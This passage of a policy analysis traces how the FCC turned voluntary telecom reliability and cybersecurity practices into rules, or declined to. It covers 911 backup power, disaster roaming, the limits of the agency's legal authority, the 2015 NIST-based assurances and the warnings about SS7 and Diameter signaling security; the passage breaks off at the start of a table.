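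The FCC based the rule on the councils' practices but made several of them more specific. The councils had advised auditing circuits "periodically", and the FCC changed this to once a year. Verizon and Frontier had favored audits every three years, and Fairfax County at least every two. The councils had also given general advice to have backup power. The FCC specified 24 hours of it at central offices that serve a call center and 72 hours at those that direct 911 calls for a whole region. The advice on testing generators needed little change.

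ATIS again opposed any mandate, but individual carriers were more accommodating. Verizon supported an annual certification program, and Frontier preferred certification to the other forms of regulation under discussion. AT&T wanted managers below the rank of officer to be able to sign the certifications, since they knew more about local audits. The FCC refused because fixing a problem usually costs money that only an officer can commit.

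That decision addresses one cause of the Arlington failure. Verizon had a sound written procedure, but no senior employee had to certify each year that staff were following it. The decision's main weakness is that the FCC rejected routine inspections as too expensive. If an officer wrongly certifies that a generator works, the FCC may not find out until the power fails.

### Sharing networks in a disaster, 2016 to 2022

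The 2013 rule did not generally apply to wireless carriers. Three months before adopting it, the FCC had proposed that they publish the percentage of their cell sites operating each day during and after a major disaster, according to CommLawBlog's *FCC Imposes New Requirements for 911 System Service Providers* (2013). This would have let customers compare companies. In 2016 the national wireless carriers agreed to a voluntary Wireless Network Resiliency Cooperative Framework, which the FCC at first endorsed in place of binding rules, according to Converge Digest's *FCC begins mandatory disaster response*.

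The framework contained five commitments. Carriers would let one another's customers use their networks in a disaster when technically feasible, and help one another restore service. They would also work with local governments, encourage consumers to prepare, and keep the public informed about repairs. By 2022 six carriers and CTIA had signed, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Makes Wireless Network Resiliency Cooperation Mandatory* (2022).

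In June 2022 the FCC made the framework binding as the Mandatory Disaster Response Initiative. It cited damage from Hurricane Ida, which had struck Louisiana the previous August, as well as earthquakes in Puerto Rico and winter storms in Texas. Of the five rules, this one stayed closest to its voluntary version. TLP's *FCC Adopts New Wireless Resiliency Rules* (2022) says the rule largely wrote the existing framework into law.

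The rule extended the voluntary commitments to every company that runs its own mobile network, including those that had not signed them, and to a wider range of emergencies. It also requires these companies to enter into roaming agreements and adds duties to test and report (FCC, 2022). These changes suggest that the FCC objected less to the content of the commitments than to their limited reach. Roaming requires at least two willing companies, so a commitment by six carriers is of little help where the only working network belongs to a company that did not sign.

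CTIA and the Competitive Carriers Association, which represents smaller companies, asked the FCC for clarification and partial reconsideration, a much milder response than the 2007 lawsuit. The largest carriers had been working under the framework since 2016, so they probably had less to change. When the FCC (2023) ruled on the request, the initiative still had five mandatory provisions for all such providers.

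### Triggers and delays

Each delay in the table runs from the last major disaster or failure that the FCC considered until the date it adopted the rule.

| Subject | Voluntary since | Disaster or failure | Rule adopted | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider outage reports that assess best practices | 1992 | Outages of 1990 and 1991 | July 1994 | 34 months | Took effect |
| Outage reports from wireless carriers | 1999 | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | August 2004 | 35 months | Took effect |
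| Backup power, including cell sites | 2005 or earlier | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | May 2007 | 21 months | Never took effect |
| 911 circuits, backup power and monitoring | 2005 or earlier | Derecho, June 2012 | December 2013 | 17 months | Took effect |
| Wireless cooperation in disasters | 2016 | Hurricane Ida, August 2021 | June 2022 | 10 months | Took effect |

The starting dates are approximate. In the first case, carriers began reporting smaller outages in 1992, but it was 1993 before the council published the practices they would have to assess. The main practices for backup power and 911 circuits first appeared in 2005 or earlier.

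A disaster preceded every rule, but it was not always the immediate cause. The council itself had asked for most of the 1994 changes, which dealt with information. The 2004 rule also dealt with information, and the FCC's main argument for it was that the voluntary trials had failed. The three rules on equipment or conduct each followed a particular disaster, which the FCC cited as a reason to act. Evidence of neglect had not been enough on its own. FCC staff knew by 2010 that carriers were failing to keep 911 circuits on separate routes, but they responded with a notice rather than a rule. Three cases are too few to prove that such rules require a disaster.

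A disaster alone was not enough to turn voluntary practices into binding rules. After Hurricane Katrina, the FCC adopted a backup power rule that never took effect. Eleven months after Superstorm Sandy in October 2012, it proposed requiring daily figures on cell sites, but then accepted a voluntary framework instead. After AT&T's nationwide outage in 2024, the FCC publicized the existing voluntary practices again.

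The 2007 and 2013 rules on backup power both set a standard of 24 hours at central offices. The 2007 rule also covered cell sites, where batteries were expensive and sometimes too heavy, and it gave carriers less freedom to propose alternatives. The 2013 rule applied only to certain central offices and accepted reasonable alternatives. These differences probably helped the 2013 rule survive. But the budget office had rejected the 2007 rule because it lacked a round of public comment, so a demanding rule might also have survived with a better procedure.

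The delay after a disaster fell from almost three years to ten months. The FCC's task was much easier in 2022 than in 2007 because it had a text that the industry had written and the largest carriers already accepted. The shorter delay therefore does not necessarily mean that the FCC had become quicker to regulate.

Counting from the disaster also leaves out the years when the advice already existed. When the derecho struck, the best practice on circuit audits was at least seven years old, and FCC staff had been warning carriers about circuit diversity for more than two years. The first full certifications were not due until about two years after the FCC adopted the 2013 rule.

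## What the law lets the FCC require

The FCC can require only what Congress has authorized, and Congress has given it different powers over different services. It has broad powers over telephone service, somewhat different ones over mobile service and much weaker ones over home internet access, even when one company sells all three partly over the same fiber.

### Where the powers come from

Most of the FCC's relevant powers are in the Communications Act of 1934. Title II covers common carriers, which are companies that offer to carry communications for the public. Section 201 requires their practices to be "just and reasonable", and section 214(d) lets the FCC order a carrier, after a chance for a hearing, to provide adequate facilities. The 1992 duty to report outages was part of the FCC's rules for common carriers. In January 2025 the FCC proposed rules based on the tentative view that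 Title II covers security too, because a carrier's choice of technology and contractors is one of its practices. The agency later withdrew the proposal, so no court reviewed that view.

Another part of section 214 requires a carrier to get the FCC's approval to build or operate a line, and the FCC may attach conditions. The agency has used this power most forcefully to exclude companies from the US market. Citing national security, it revoked China Telecom's American operating authority in 2021 and that of Pacific Networks and ComNet in 2022. A federal appeals court upheld both decisions in 2023.

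Title III covers radio. A mobile carrier needs FCC licenses for its frequencies, and the agency can change the terms of a license if it finds the change serves the public interest. The 2022 rule on sharing mobile networks in a disaster rests partly on these powers. They also apply to mobile internet service. In 2011 the FCC required carriers to offer one another data roaming on commercially reasonable terms, and an appeals court upheld the rule under Title III the next year, even though mobile internet providers were not then common carriers. A company that sells home internet access over a cable needs no radio license for it, so the FCC has no equivalent power over that service.

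Congress has also passed separate laws on emergency calls, which matter most for services that don't fit the older categories. In 2005 the FCC required internet telephone companies to connect their customers to 911, although it had not decided whether these companies were common carriers. It relied largely on its ancillary powers, which let it regulate without express instruction from Congress when doing so is reasonably necessary to carry out a duty Congress has given it. A court upheld the rule in 2006, and Congress wrote the 911 requirement into law in 2008. The FCC's 2013 rule on 911 network reliability drew on the emergency-call laws as well as Title II.

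The FCC can also attach duties to subsidies, which carriers are free to decline. Carriers that accept certain rural subsidies must have cybersecurity plans that reflect a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The FCC's powers differ so much that a rule for the whole industry has to rest on several of them. Its January 2025 proposal would have required security plans from more than a dozen kinds of company, including broadcasters, satellite operators and internet providers, so the agency had to argue that its powers together covered them all.

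### Is broadband a common-carrier service?

The largest gap in these powers is in broadband. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications services, which carry a customer's information unchanged between points the customer chooses, from information services, which give the customer a way to obtain, store, process or otherwise use information. A company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services. So if broadband is an information service, sections 201 and 214 do not apply to it, even when the same company is a common carrier for telephone calls.

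Broadband has features of both a telecommunications service and an information service. A customer buys a connection that carries data to and from any website, much as a telephone line carries speech. But the provider also looks up internet addresses and may store copies of popular material close to its customers. In 2005 the Supreme Court found the law ambiguous and accepted the FCC's view that cable broadband was an information service.

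In 2008 the FCC used its ancillary powers, rather than Title II, to rule against Comcast for interfering with customers' use of file-sharing software. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the order because the agency had not tied it to any specific duty in the statute, and Congress's general statements of policy were not enough. A broadband reliability rule based on those powers would face the same test.

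In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which gave it Title II powers over broadband. A new majority reversed this in 2017, and another restored it in April 2024, giving more weight than before to national security and reliability. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had upheld the 2015 order and most of the 2017 order, even though the FCC had interpreted the same words in opposite ways. The court could uphold both interpretations because, under a 1984 precedent, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

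The Supreme Court overruled that precedent in June 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they may not accept it merely because the text is unclear. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this approach and set aside the 2024 order. It held that broadband is an information service because providers offer customers the ability to retrieve information. The decision also removed part of the legal basis for a proposed rule on internet routing.

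A future FCC majority therefore can't switch the classification back on its own. It would have to persuade a court that the Sixth Circuit misread the statute, or persuade Congress to amend the statute. *Loper Bright* matters less where a statute plainly grants a power, because the FCC then needs less deference from the courts.

Congress gave a 1994 wiretap law a broader definition of a carrier, and the FCC has applied that law to broadband providers since 2005, according to its *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). But being covered by that law does not by itself make those providers subject to Title II.

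### The 2025 undersea-cable rule

The FCC's authority over undersea cables is much clearer. The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a license to land a cable that connects the United States to a foreign country, or one part of the United States to another. The FCC does the licensing, and the Act allows the government to withhold or revoke a license to promote national security.

The FCC's three commissioners adopted *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) in August 2025 without dissent. It requires every applicant and licensee to certify that it has a plan for cybersecurity and physical security, or will have one by a set date. The plan must identify the company's risks, the measures it uses against them and how it ensures those measures work. It must also cover risks from suppliers. A senior officer must sign the plan, and the company must keep supporting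 records for two years and answer for its contractors' failures. The FCC can ask to see any plan, and it rejected a cable television association's request to limit this to cases of specific need.

Although the FCC had clear authority, it left each company free to choose its own security measures. It presumes that a plan is good enough if it follows an established framework, such as NIST's, and incorporates recognized best practices. The agency had considered requiring six specific precautions, including changing default passwords, installing security updates promptly and using firewalls, but decided only to "expect" companies to consider these or reasonable alternatives.

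Some companies disputed the reach of the 1921 Act. Lumen, a large network operator, argued that a cable between two places in the same state does not connect two "portions" of the country. In response, the FCC cited a 1909 dictionary that defines a portion as a part of any whole, along with testimony from the 1921 hearings. An association of Alaskan carriers argued that cables from Alaska to other states need no license, because the Act exempts cables within the continental United States. The FCC replied that the exemption covers only cables that lie entirely within the continental United States, and that a cable from Alaska to another state has to cross international waters. Neither argument applied to cables that run to foreign countries, which are the main group.

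The objections to the security plans themselves were mostly practical. Companies disagreed about who should sign and complained that the plans overlapped with security agreements some already had with other agencies. The FCC let a chief information security officer sign, and it presumes that a company meets the new requirement if it fully implements such an agreement. Most of the order took effect on November 26, 2025, but several sections were due to take effect later, including the one that makes a security plan a condition of new licenses (Federal Register, 2025). In 2026 the FCC extended this requirement to companies that own or operate the equipment at the ends of a cable, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC establishes new submarine cable licensing requirements seeks comment on additional measures*.

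### Can the FCC fine a carrier without a jury?

A rule's force also depends on the penalty for breaking it. In 2024 the FCC fined four mobile carriers for failing to protect customers' location data, a duty under Title II. It fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. The companies had sold the data through intermediaries, and a Missouri sheriff had reportedly obtained some of it by uploading irrelevant documents instead of a warrant.

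The FCC's usual procedure has these steps:

1. The agency sends the company a notice setting out the suspected violation and the proposed fine.
2. The company replies in writing.
3. The agency decides whether the company is liable and issues an order that sets the fine.
4. The company can pay and ask an appeals court to review the order, without a jury. Or it can refuse to pay and wait.
5. If it refuses, the Justice Department has five years in which to sue. The case then goes to a new trial, at which the company can have a jury.

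The carriers paid and appealed. They argued that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury trial in many civil cases, entitled them to one before the FCC could fine them. They relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for fraud through its in-house process. In 2025 one appeals court agreed with AT&T and threw out its fine, while two others upheld the fines on Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint.

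On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court resolved the conflict in the FCC's favor, by eight votes to one, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* The Court reasoned that the procedure is constitutional because the FCC's orders do not require anyone to pay. The agency can't seize a company's assets, and an unpaid fine earns no interest and brings no further penalty. The FCC may not hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings, though it may examine the same facts again. If the Justice Department sues, it has to prove the whole case from the beginning.

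Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the law should be read this way from now on, but dissented because the carriers had had no reason to expect this reading. The orders had told them to pay within 30 days, and when they paid, no carrier had ever had a jury trial in such a case. The majority left open whether the carriers could recover their money by arguing that the orders had misled them.

The FCC thus kept its procedure but lost some of its leverage. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, which the Justice Department may decide not to bring. Suppose a carrier expects the department to sue in half of such cases and win four-fifths of those. A $57 million fine then has an expected cost of about $23 million. The added legal fees and any damage to their reputations may still persuade many companies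 to settle.

The ruling probably matters most for loosely worded duties. The government could fairly easily prove to a jury that a carrier had skipped an annual audit of its 911 circuits, but it would have a harder time proving that the carrier's measures were not "reasonable", especially if the carrier had its own engineers testify. The FCC has other ways to enforce its rules. Its staff can order repairs under the 2013 rule on 911, and carriers need its approval for many licenses and mergers.

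### Does weak authority explain the reliance on advice?

The FCC began with voluntary practices for telephone networks, where its legal powers were strongest. This suggests that a lack of power was not the main reason for choosing them. If it had been, the FCC should have used rules for telephone networks and advice for broadband. The table sorts the main cases.

| Case | Did the FCC have the power to require more? | What it did |
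|---|---|---|
| Telephone outages, 1990 and 1991 | Probably, under Title II | Required reports and created a council |
| Backup power at cell sites, 2007 | Never settled; the rule failed over procedure | Adopted a rule, then gave it up |
| Separate routes for 911 circuits, 2010 | Yes, for telephone carriers | Issued a reminder |
| Mobile service in disasters, 2016 | Yes, under Title III | Accepted a voluntary framework |
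| AT&T's mobile outage, 2024 | Yes, at least for voice calls | Issued a reminder |
| Broadband reliability, 2017 to early 2024 | Little, after its own reclassification | Relied mainly on voluntary practices |
| Broadband reliability since January 2025 | Little, after the Sixth Circuit's decision | Relied mainly on voluntary practices |

The 2016 case is the best evidence that the FCC relied on voluntary practices by choice, because it made the framework binding six years later without new power from Congress. The 911 circuits case is similar, since the Title II powers behind the 2013 rule were already decades old when FCC staff sent out their reminder in 2010. The 1991 case is less certain. An FCC official said then that only Congress could impose a further duty to cooperate, and a court might have agreed. But section 214(d) already let the agency order a carrier to provide adequate facilities,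 which would have covered backup power, for example.

Broadband is the best example for the opposite view, but it supports that view only in part. Between 2017 and 2024 the FCC lacked Title II powers over broadband because its own majority had given them up. The limit has been outside the agency's control only since the Sixth Circuit's decision.

Doubts about its authority can also influence a regulator that does have the power to act. A rule that ends up in court takes years and may fail, so a voluntary agreement can look better even to commissioners who would prefer a rule. In November 2025, the FCC withdrew a ruling on carriers' cybersecurity, calling it both unlawful and ineffective. It also dropped its proposal for industry-wide security plans, calling it unnecessary. That proposal had much in common with the cable rule that the same chairman had led the FCC to adopt three months earlier.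 Both included plans that the FCC could inspect, two years of records and responsibility for contractors.

Debra Jordan, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, asked a Senate subcommittee why the FCC should not extend such plans from a few groups of companies to all communications providers (*Testimony of Debra Jordan*, 2025). The reason is partly legal for home broadband, but mainly a matter of policy for telephone and mobile service. The FCC has gone further when it wanted to. In June 2026 it required participants in the national emergency alert systems to use strong passwords, timely security patches and firewalls, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). Ten months earlier, it had declined to require closely similar precautions of cable companies.

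Weak legal authority is likely to explain more of the FCC's reliance on voluntary practices in the future than it has in the past. Carriers are replacing traditional telephone lines with internet-based service, which the FCC long avoided classifying. Separate statutes cover emergency calls over the new networks, but for most other traffic the agency will increasingly have to show that it has any power to set a standard.

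## The 2015 cybersecurity framework and carriers' assurances

In June 2014 the FCC still classified broadband as an information service, so it had little power to set security standards for internet providers. Chairman Tom Wheeler gave a different reason for not setting any, which was that rules could not keep up with attackers. He argued that companies should therefore manage the risk themselves and show the FCC that they were doing it well. Nine months later CSRIC proposed three ways for companies to demonstrate this to the FCC.

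### Wheeler's offer

Wheeler made the offer on June 12, 2014, at the American Enterprise Institute, a research organization in Washington. In his speech, *Remarks of FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler American Enterprise Institute*, he described a "new regulatory paradigm" in which the FCC would rely on industry and the market first and keep other options in case that failed.

Under the offer, the industry's effort had to be more dynamic than traditional regulation and "more measurably effective" than trusting the market or voluntary best practices, FedScoop (2014) reported. This was a striking demand from an FCC chairman, since the agency had relied on voluntary practices for more than twenty years. According to Next TV's *Wheeler*, the chairman also warned that proving effectiveness would take a level of transparency that companies might need time to get used to. Wheeler told the RSA cybersecurity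 conference that the proof would have to be more than glossy PowerPoints, Next TV reported.

Comcast welcomed the approach the same day and said it already worked daily to find and stop threats, according to the Benton Institute's *Comcast Supports FCC Chairman Wheeler's New Cybersecurity 'Paradigm'* (2014). The FCC asked CSRIC to recommend how companies should demonstrate such work, so the companies facing Wheeler's test would help design it.

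### The NIST framework and Working Group 4

CSRIC started from the voluntary framework that NIST, part of the Commerce Department, had published in February 2014 on President Obama's orders. It has three parts, as GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) explains:

- The core lists security activities and the results they should achieve, with references to existing technical standards. The 2014 version had 98 of these results, called subcategories. One is that the organization keeps an inventory of its devices.
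- A profile records which results a company achieves now and which it is aiming for.
- Four tiers describe how thoroughly a company manages cyber risk, from improvised responses to continual improvement.

A company compares its current profile with its target and decides which gaps are worth closing. The framework sets no minimum level of security, so two companies can use it and end up with very different security. In a December 2013 memo, NIST defined adoption broadly to mean any use of the framework as a key part of a systematic process for managing cyber risk. A company that carefully considered all 98 results and decided to pursue 40 of them would count as having adopted the framework.

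CSRIC IV assigned its Working Group 4 to adapt the framework. The FCC wanted companies to give both it and the public assurances that could be tailored to each company's risks, were based on "meaningful indicators" of success, and could be assessed by people inside and outside the company.

More than 100 people worked on the answer for a year. They formed separate groups for broadcast, cable, satellite, wireless and wireline companies, whose networks and resources differ greatly. For example, there were more than 15,000 radio stations but only about 160 wireless carriers with their own networks, which ran more than 304,000 cell sites. Each group decided which of the 98 subcategories applied to its segment, gave an illustrative ranking of those, and assessed how hard each would be to put into practice and how well it would work. Five more groups studied subjects common to all the segments,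 including the main threats and the problems of small companies.

CSRIC unanimously adopted *Cybersecurity Risk Management and Best Practices* (2015) on March 18, 2015, according to an FCC notice (2015). The report runs to more than 400 pages. About 120 of them cover the framework's requirements and the barriers to carrying it out, but only 15 cover measurement, which Wheeler's test depended on. Page counts are a crude guide to effort.

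### The three assurances

| Assurance | Who would learn what | Protection for the information | What would follow a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential meetings | The FCC and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would hear how each willing company managed cyber risk, what attacks it had faced and how it had responded. | A federal program for infrastructure secrets, or a legal equivalent | No set consequence; officials could try to persuade the company to improve. |
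| Sector annual report | DHS and a council of government agencies, including the FCC, would read about threats to each segment and its efforts against them. | The industry's own council would decide what to include. | None for any company, since the report would describe whole segments. |
| Outreach program | Companies would learn how to use the framework, and DHS would learn which ones took part. | Hardly any needed | Nobody would ask for an answer. |

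Congress created Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, the program in the first row, in 2002 to encourage companies to tell DHS about their weak points. The program exempts companies' submissions from public-records requests and restricts the use of those submissions in civil lawsuits. The Communications Sector Coordinating Council, through which companies and trade associations deal with the government on security, produced the annual report. DHS ran the outreach program, which offered webinars and other help with the framework.

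The FCC would learn about individual companies only through the meetings, and customers would not learn about individual companies from any of the three assurances. CSRIC's report also left basic details open. The day after CSRIC adopted it, the FCC asked for public comment on how to make the meetings informative and what the annual report should measure.

### What became of the meetings

Goldthorp, the FCC official responsible for cybersecurity and reliability, told a conference in May 2016 that the agency was meeting individual providers to discuss how they managed cyber risk, and called this "the path we're on" (*Engagement between Regulator Forum and ISAO SO*, 2016). Eight months later David Simpson, the head of the FCC's public safety bureau, described the meetings as something the agency was still preparing to launch, but he also wrote that FCC staff routinely discussed cyber risks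 with companies (*Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, 2017). The most likely explanation is that informal talks went ahead while the protected program that CSRIC had recommended did not. Neither official said how many meetings had taken place.

One obstacle was the meetings' lack of legal protection. The commissioners had before them a draft declaratory ruling (an agency's statement of what existing law already requires) that would have shielded the meetings from the FCC's enforcement and regulatory processes. They had not adopted it by January 2017, 22 months after CSRIC's report.

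Time was another limit. CSRIC counted more than 1,000 wireline companies in addition to the wireless carriers, so at two meetings a week FCC staff would have needed more than 11 years to meet each company once. It would have been sensible to start with the largest carriers, which serve most customers, but that would have delayed meetings with the small carriers, which the councils' surveys had also tended to miss.

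Even so, a presidential commission recommended similar meetings for every infrastructure sector, and a former FCC cybersecurity lawyer called the telecom plan the "DNA" of that recommendation, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CSRIC proposal seen as basis for cyber commission recommendation on confidential meetings*.

### The white paper of January 2017

Simpson's account of the meetings appeared in a white paper dated January 18, 2017, two days before the change of administration. The paper extended to cybersecurity the familiar argument that companies left to the market spend too little on protecting others. It added that a careless neighboring network can undo a provider's precautions, which gives every provider less reason to pay for them.

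Simpson nevertheless agreed with the industry that detailed rules could never keep pace with the threats. The paper recommended adopting the draft ruling on meetings and renewing CSRIC. It also suggested making carriers report cyber incidents that do not interrupt service, such as a diversion of internet traffic that lets outsiders inspect it. AT&T disputed the paper's account of the FCC's role in cybersecurity, according to the Law360 headline *AT&T Denies FCC Role On Cybersecurity*.

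On February 3, 16 days after the white paper's release, the bureau's acting chief withdrew it under the new chairman, Ajit Pai, and declared that it would have no legal or other effect. The order, the FCC's *Public Safety & Homeland Security Bureau White Paper on Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (2017), gave no reasons. It did not have to, because the FCC may set aside a staff decision within 30 days for any reason, according to Kelley Drye's *Chairman Pai Launches Rollback of Recent FCC Actions*. The bureau also ended an inquiry into the security of 5G networks.

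Two days later, *FCC Chairman Pai Statement On Revoking Midnight Regulations* (Pai, 2017) defended the withdrawal of this and other late orders and reports. Staff had issued some without telling the commissioners in advance and others over the objections of two of the four. Pai added that none had majority support and that the leaders of the FCC's oversight committees in Congress had not wanted them. These objections to how the staff acted do not address Simpson's argument about the market.

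The white paper had imposed no duties, so its withdrawal did not change carriers' obligations, but it did remove the staff's public support for the ruling that would have protected the meetings. Pai renewed CSRIC, as the paper had suggested, but the larger change was to the bargain. Wheeler's warning that the FCC would consider alternatives depended on a majority willing to adopt them, and that majority was gone less than two years after CSRIC's report.

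### How many carriers used the framework?

In 2017 GAO asked each infrastructure sector what it had done to promote the framework. The Communications Sector Coordinating Council (2017) replied with a long list of events and publications. NTCA, an association of rural carriers, had attracted more than 2,000 attendees to a dozen events in 2016 and published a guide for its members. USTelecom, which also represents larger carriers, had spoken at a DHS outreach event and in its webinars. CSRIC's third assurance had therefore produced visible activity. The list was a fair answer to GAO's question, but attendance shows only that carriers were interested in the framework, not that they used it.

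The letter said that the sector used the framework "enthusiastically", without giving a number of companies. Its most informative passage is Verizon's 2013 description of how it chose its security measures. Verizon consulted many outside standards, including the councils' best practices, but did not follow every practice in them and wrote its own set of practices to suit its network. This is reasonable for a large carrier, but it means that outsiders cannot tell which measures Verizon has adopted just from knowing which standards it uses.

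GAO found in February 2018 that none of the nine federal agencies responsible for the 16 infrastructure sectors had measured adoption of the framework. None of the 16 industry councils had any measure of it either, because they generally did not collect such information from companies. Almost three years earlier, CSRIC had proposed using the communications sector's annual report to assure the government about cybersecurity, but the council that wrote that report was one of the 16 and could not say what share of carriers used the framework.

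Some companies did measure how well the framework worked for them. In its letter, the council mentions a May 2017 panel at which communications organizations described their methods. The council also urged NIST to keep measurement voluntary and based on self-assessment, which would make the results hard to combine.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) reported modest progress. Two of the nine agencies had developed ways to determine adoption of the framework, and two more had started. GAO also interviewed 12 organizations, only two of them from communications. All 12 used the framework fully or partly, but this is weak evidence of wider adoption because GAO had picked them at random from industry bodies' lists of organizations that used it. The interviews are better evidence about benefits, since the organizations reported improvements such as identifying more of their risks,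 though to varying degrees.

In 2022, GAO was still urging agencies to carry out its earlier recommendations on measurement. HSToday reported that DHS had promised performance metrics for the communications sector by the end of September that year.

### Candor, checklists and the public

The industry's best argument for confidential meetings is that they make it less risky for carriers to be honest. A carrier that describes a weakness in public shows attackers where to look. If it describes the weakness to an agency that can fine it, its lawyers will want to edit the description first. Small carriers had been fairly candid in their confidential outage reports about which best practices might have helped them. But those reports were compulsory, so the FCC can promise confidentiality and still require answers.

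Carriers also object to checklists. CSRIC contrasted its plan with a "prescriptive and static compliance regime", and Wheeler and Simpson largely agreed. A company that has to satisfy a list may spend money on items that matter little to its own network and neglect new threats the list omits. Some carriers had resisted even a voluntary list. In 2013, USTelecom apparently blocked recommended security controls from an early draft of a CSRIC report, according to The Verge Today's *Telecoms oppose strict cybersecurity controls get them removed from fcc report*.

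The objection to checklists is weaker for basic precautions, which change slowly. Goldthorp told the 2016 conference about hackers in Montana who had used the emergency alert system to warn that zombies were rising from their graves. They got in because broadcasters had not configured their alert equipment properly, so a short checklist would probably have stopped them.

The public, however, cannot judge assurances it cannot see. Secrecy protects careless companies from scrutiny as well as careful ones. Customers cannot use the companies' answers to choose a carrier, and outsiders cannot tell how rigorously FCC staff questioned them. The staff would also have relied on each company's description of itself, with no inspection to check it.

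Goldthorp argued that the voluntary approach to reliability had worked because the FCC could tell what condition the networks were in, and noted that no signaling failures like those of 1991 had occurred since. But the FCC relied largely on outage reports, which are much less useful for security. An intruder can copy customers' calls and messages without disrupting service, so customers may never notice. CSRIC's report cited the industry's "exceptionally high levels of service availability" in support of its security practices, but high availability does not show that a network is free of intruders.

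The FCC could have made the assurances more public without exposing any carrier's weaknesses. For example, it could have asked the 20 largest carriers the same five questions and published only the totals, such as how many had tested their attack recovery plans in the past year. Customers still could not have compared carriers, but Congress and the public could have seen whether that number rose. An outside assessor could have checked a sample of the answers. Carriers would have had to accept a few common questions, which is much less demanding than accepting a common set of security measures.

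A decade later, the FCC still relied on private assurances from carriers. In November 2025, the FCC (2025) withdrew a ruling on their cybersecurity duties, citing improvements they had demonstrated to it after the Salt Typhoon attack.

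## Warnings about signaling security, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014, researchers and federal officials have warned that outsiders can misuse the signaling network to locate people and intercept their calls and texts. CSRIC published advice on reducing the risk in 2017 and 2018, and the largest carriers told the FCC they had followed it. In 2024 the FCC was still asking how it could be confident the measures worked.

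### Why the signaling network is exposed

According to IT Brew (2024), SS7 dates from the 1970s, and Diameter, which carriers use on 4G networks, dates from the 1990s. Carriers use both to exchange information about one another's customers. When a subscriber travels abroad, for example, the foreign carrier has to check with the home carrier whether to provide service, and the home carrier has to know where to send the subscriber's calls. Carriers therefore keep a record of roughly where each phone is, and their equipment responds to queries from other networks.

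CSRIC's *Legacy Systems Risk Reductions* (2017) explains that SS7 began among a small, closed group of carriers that assumed one another's messages were genuine. This was reasonably safe while few companies had access. Then the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American networks to more competitors, mobile carriers made roaming agreements around the world, and services that send automated texts gained access. By 2017 there were about 800 recognized mobile operators, and many companies leased access to others. An outsider who gets in through a careless or dishonest company can send messages that look as trustworthy as any carrier's.

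Diameter has better security tools than SS7, but it did not solve the problem. It does the same job between many of the same companies, and CSRIC's *Recommendations to Mitigate Security Risks for Diameter Networks* (2018) identified a new risk that one network could pose as another. Phones on newer networks can also fall back to the older protocols.

Outsiders can usually locate a phone only to the area around a cell tower, but that is enough to follow an official or a journalist from city to city. Intercepted texts can include the codes that banks send to confirm a payment. In 2017 the European carrier O2-Telefónica confirmed that criminals had exploited SS7 to drain German bank accounts, IT Brew reported. Even a fairly simple network can detect mass tracking or eavesdropping, so the danger is mainly to people whom someone has a reason to single out.

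### From demonstrations to advice

In August 2014 the technology site Motherboard explained how SS7 data could reveal a phone's location, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024). That December the researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl demonstrated weaknesses in SS7 at a hackers' conference in Hamburg. On April 17, 2016, the CBS program *60 Minutes* brought the subject to a much larger audience by showing that attackers could use SS7 to track a subscriber.

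CSRIC formed a working group on SS7 that June. According to NPSTC's *CSRIC Launches Group to Study Signaling System 7 Security* (2016), the FCC's David Simpson warned that companies do not want to put "another penny" into a system near the end of its life, when the risk is often greatest.

The group, which consulted Nohl, finished its report in March 2017. Its most important recommendation was filtering, which means checking signaling messages from other networks and rejecting those the networks have no legitimate reason to send. The group's experts thought the vast majority of known threats relied on a few message types, all of which carriers could block. But nearly all signaling traffic is legitimate, so carriers had to set their filters carefully to avoid disrupting service.

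The recommendations were worded as mildly as many of the councils' older practices. Six of the nine recommendations to industry were to "continue" doing something, so a carrier that had done little could comply by doing slightly more. The detailed filtering rules came from the GSMA, the mobile industry's global trade association. At the time, the GSMA shared them only with its members, so outsiders could not check a carrier's filters against them.

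That same month, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Lieu urged the FCC to implement the recommendations. In August 2017, FCC staff published a notice encouraging carriers to adopt them. *FCC Promotes Best Practices for SS7 Communications* (2017), an alert from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, repeated the message and stressed that adoption was voluntary.

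CSRIC extended the advice to Diameter in March 2018. It said carriers could reuse the successful "playbook" they had followed on SS7, but the FCC did not ask carriers what they had done about SS7 until three weeks after the report. CSRIC also found few if any attacks on Diameter in working networks, largely because carriers did not yet use it widely for roaming. Carriers therefore had an unusual chance to act before much harm occurred.

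ENISA, Europe's cybersecurity agency, took a firmer line the same month in *Signalling Security in Telecom SS7/Diameter/5G* (2018), advising the European Commission to consider minimum security requirements for carriers that would cover signaling. CSRIC continued to issue advice, including *Risks to 5G from Legacy Vulnerabilities and Best Practices for Mitigation* (2020), on the dangers older systems pose to 5G networks.

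### What the carriers reported

The FCC asked for public comment on SS7 in 2018 and on Diameter in 2020. AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile, Verizon and CTIA replied both times. The table lists CSRIC's main recommendations alongside the FCC's later summary of the replies.

| Recommendation | Who was to act | What carriers reported |
|---|---|---|
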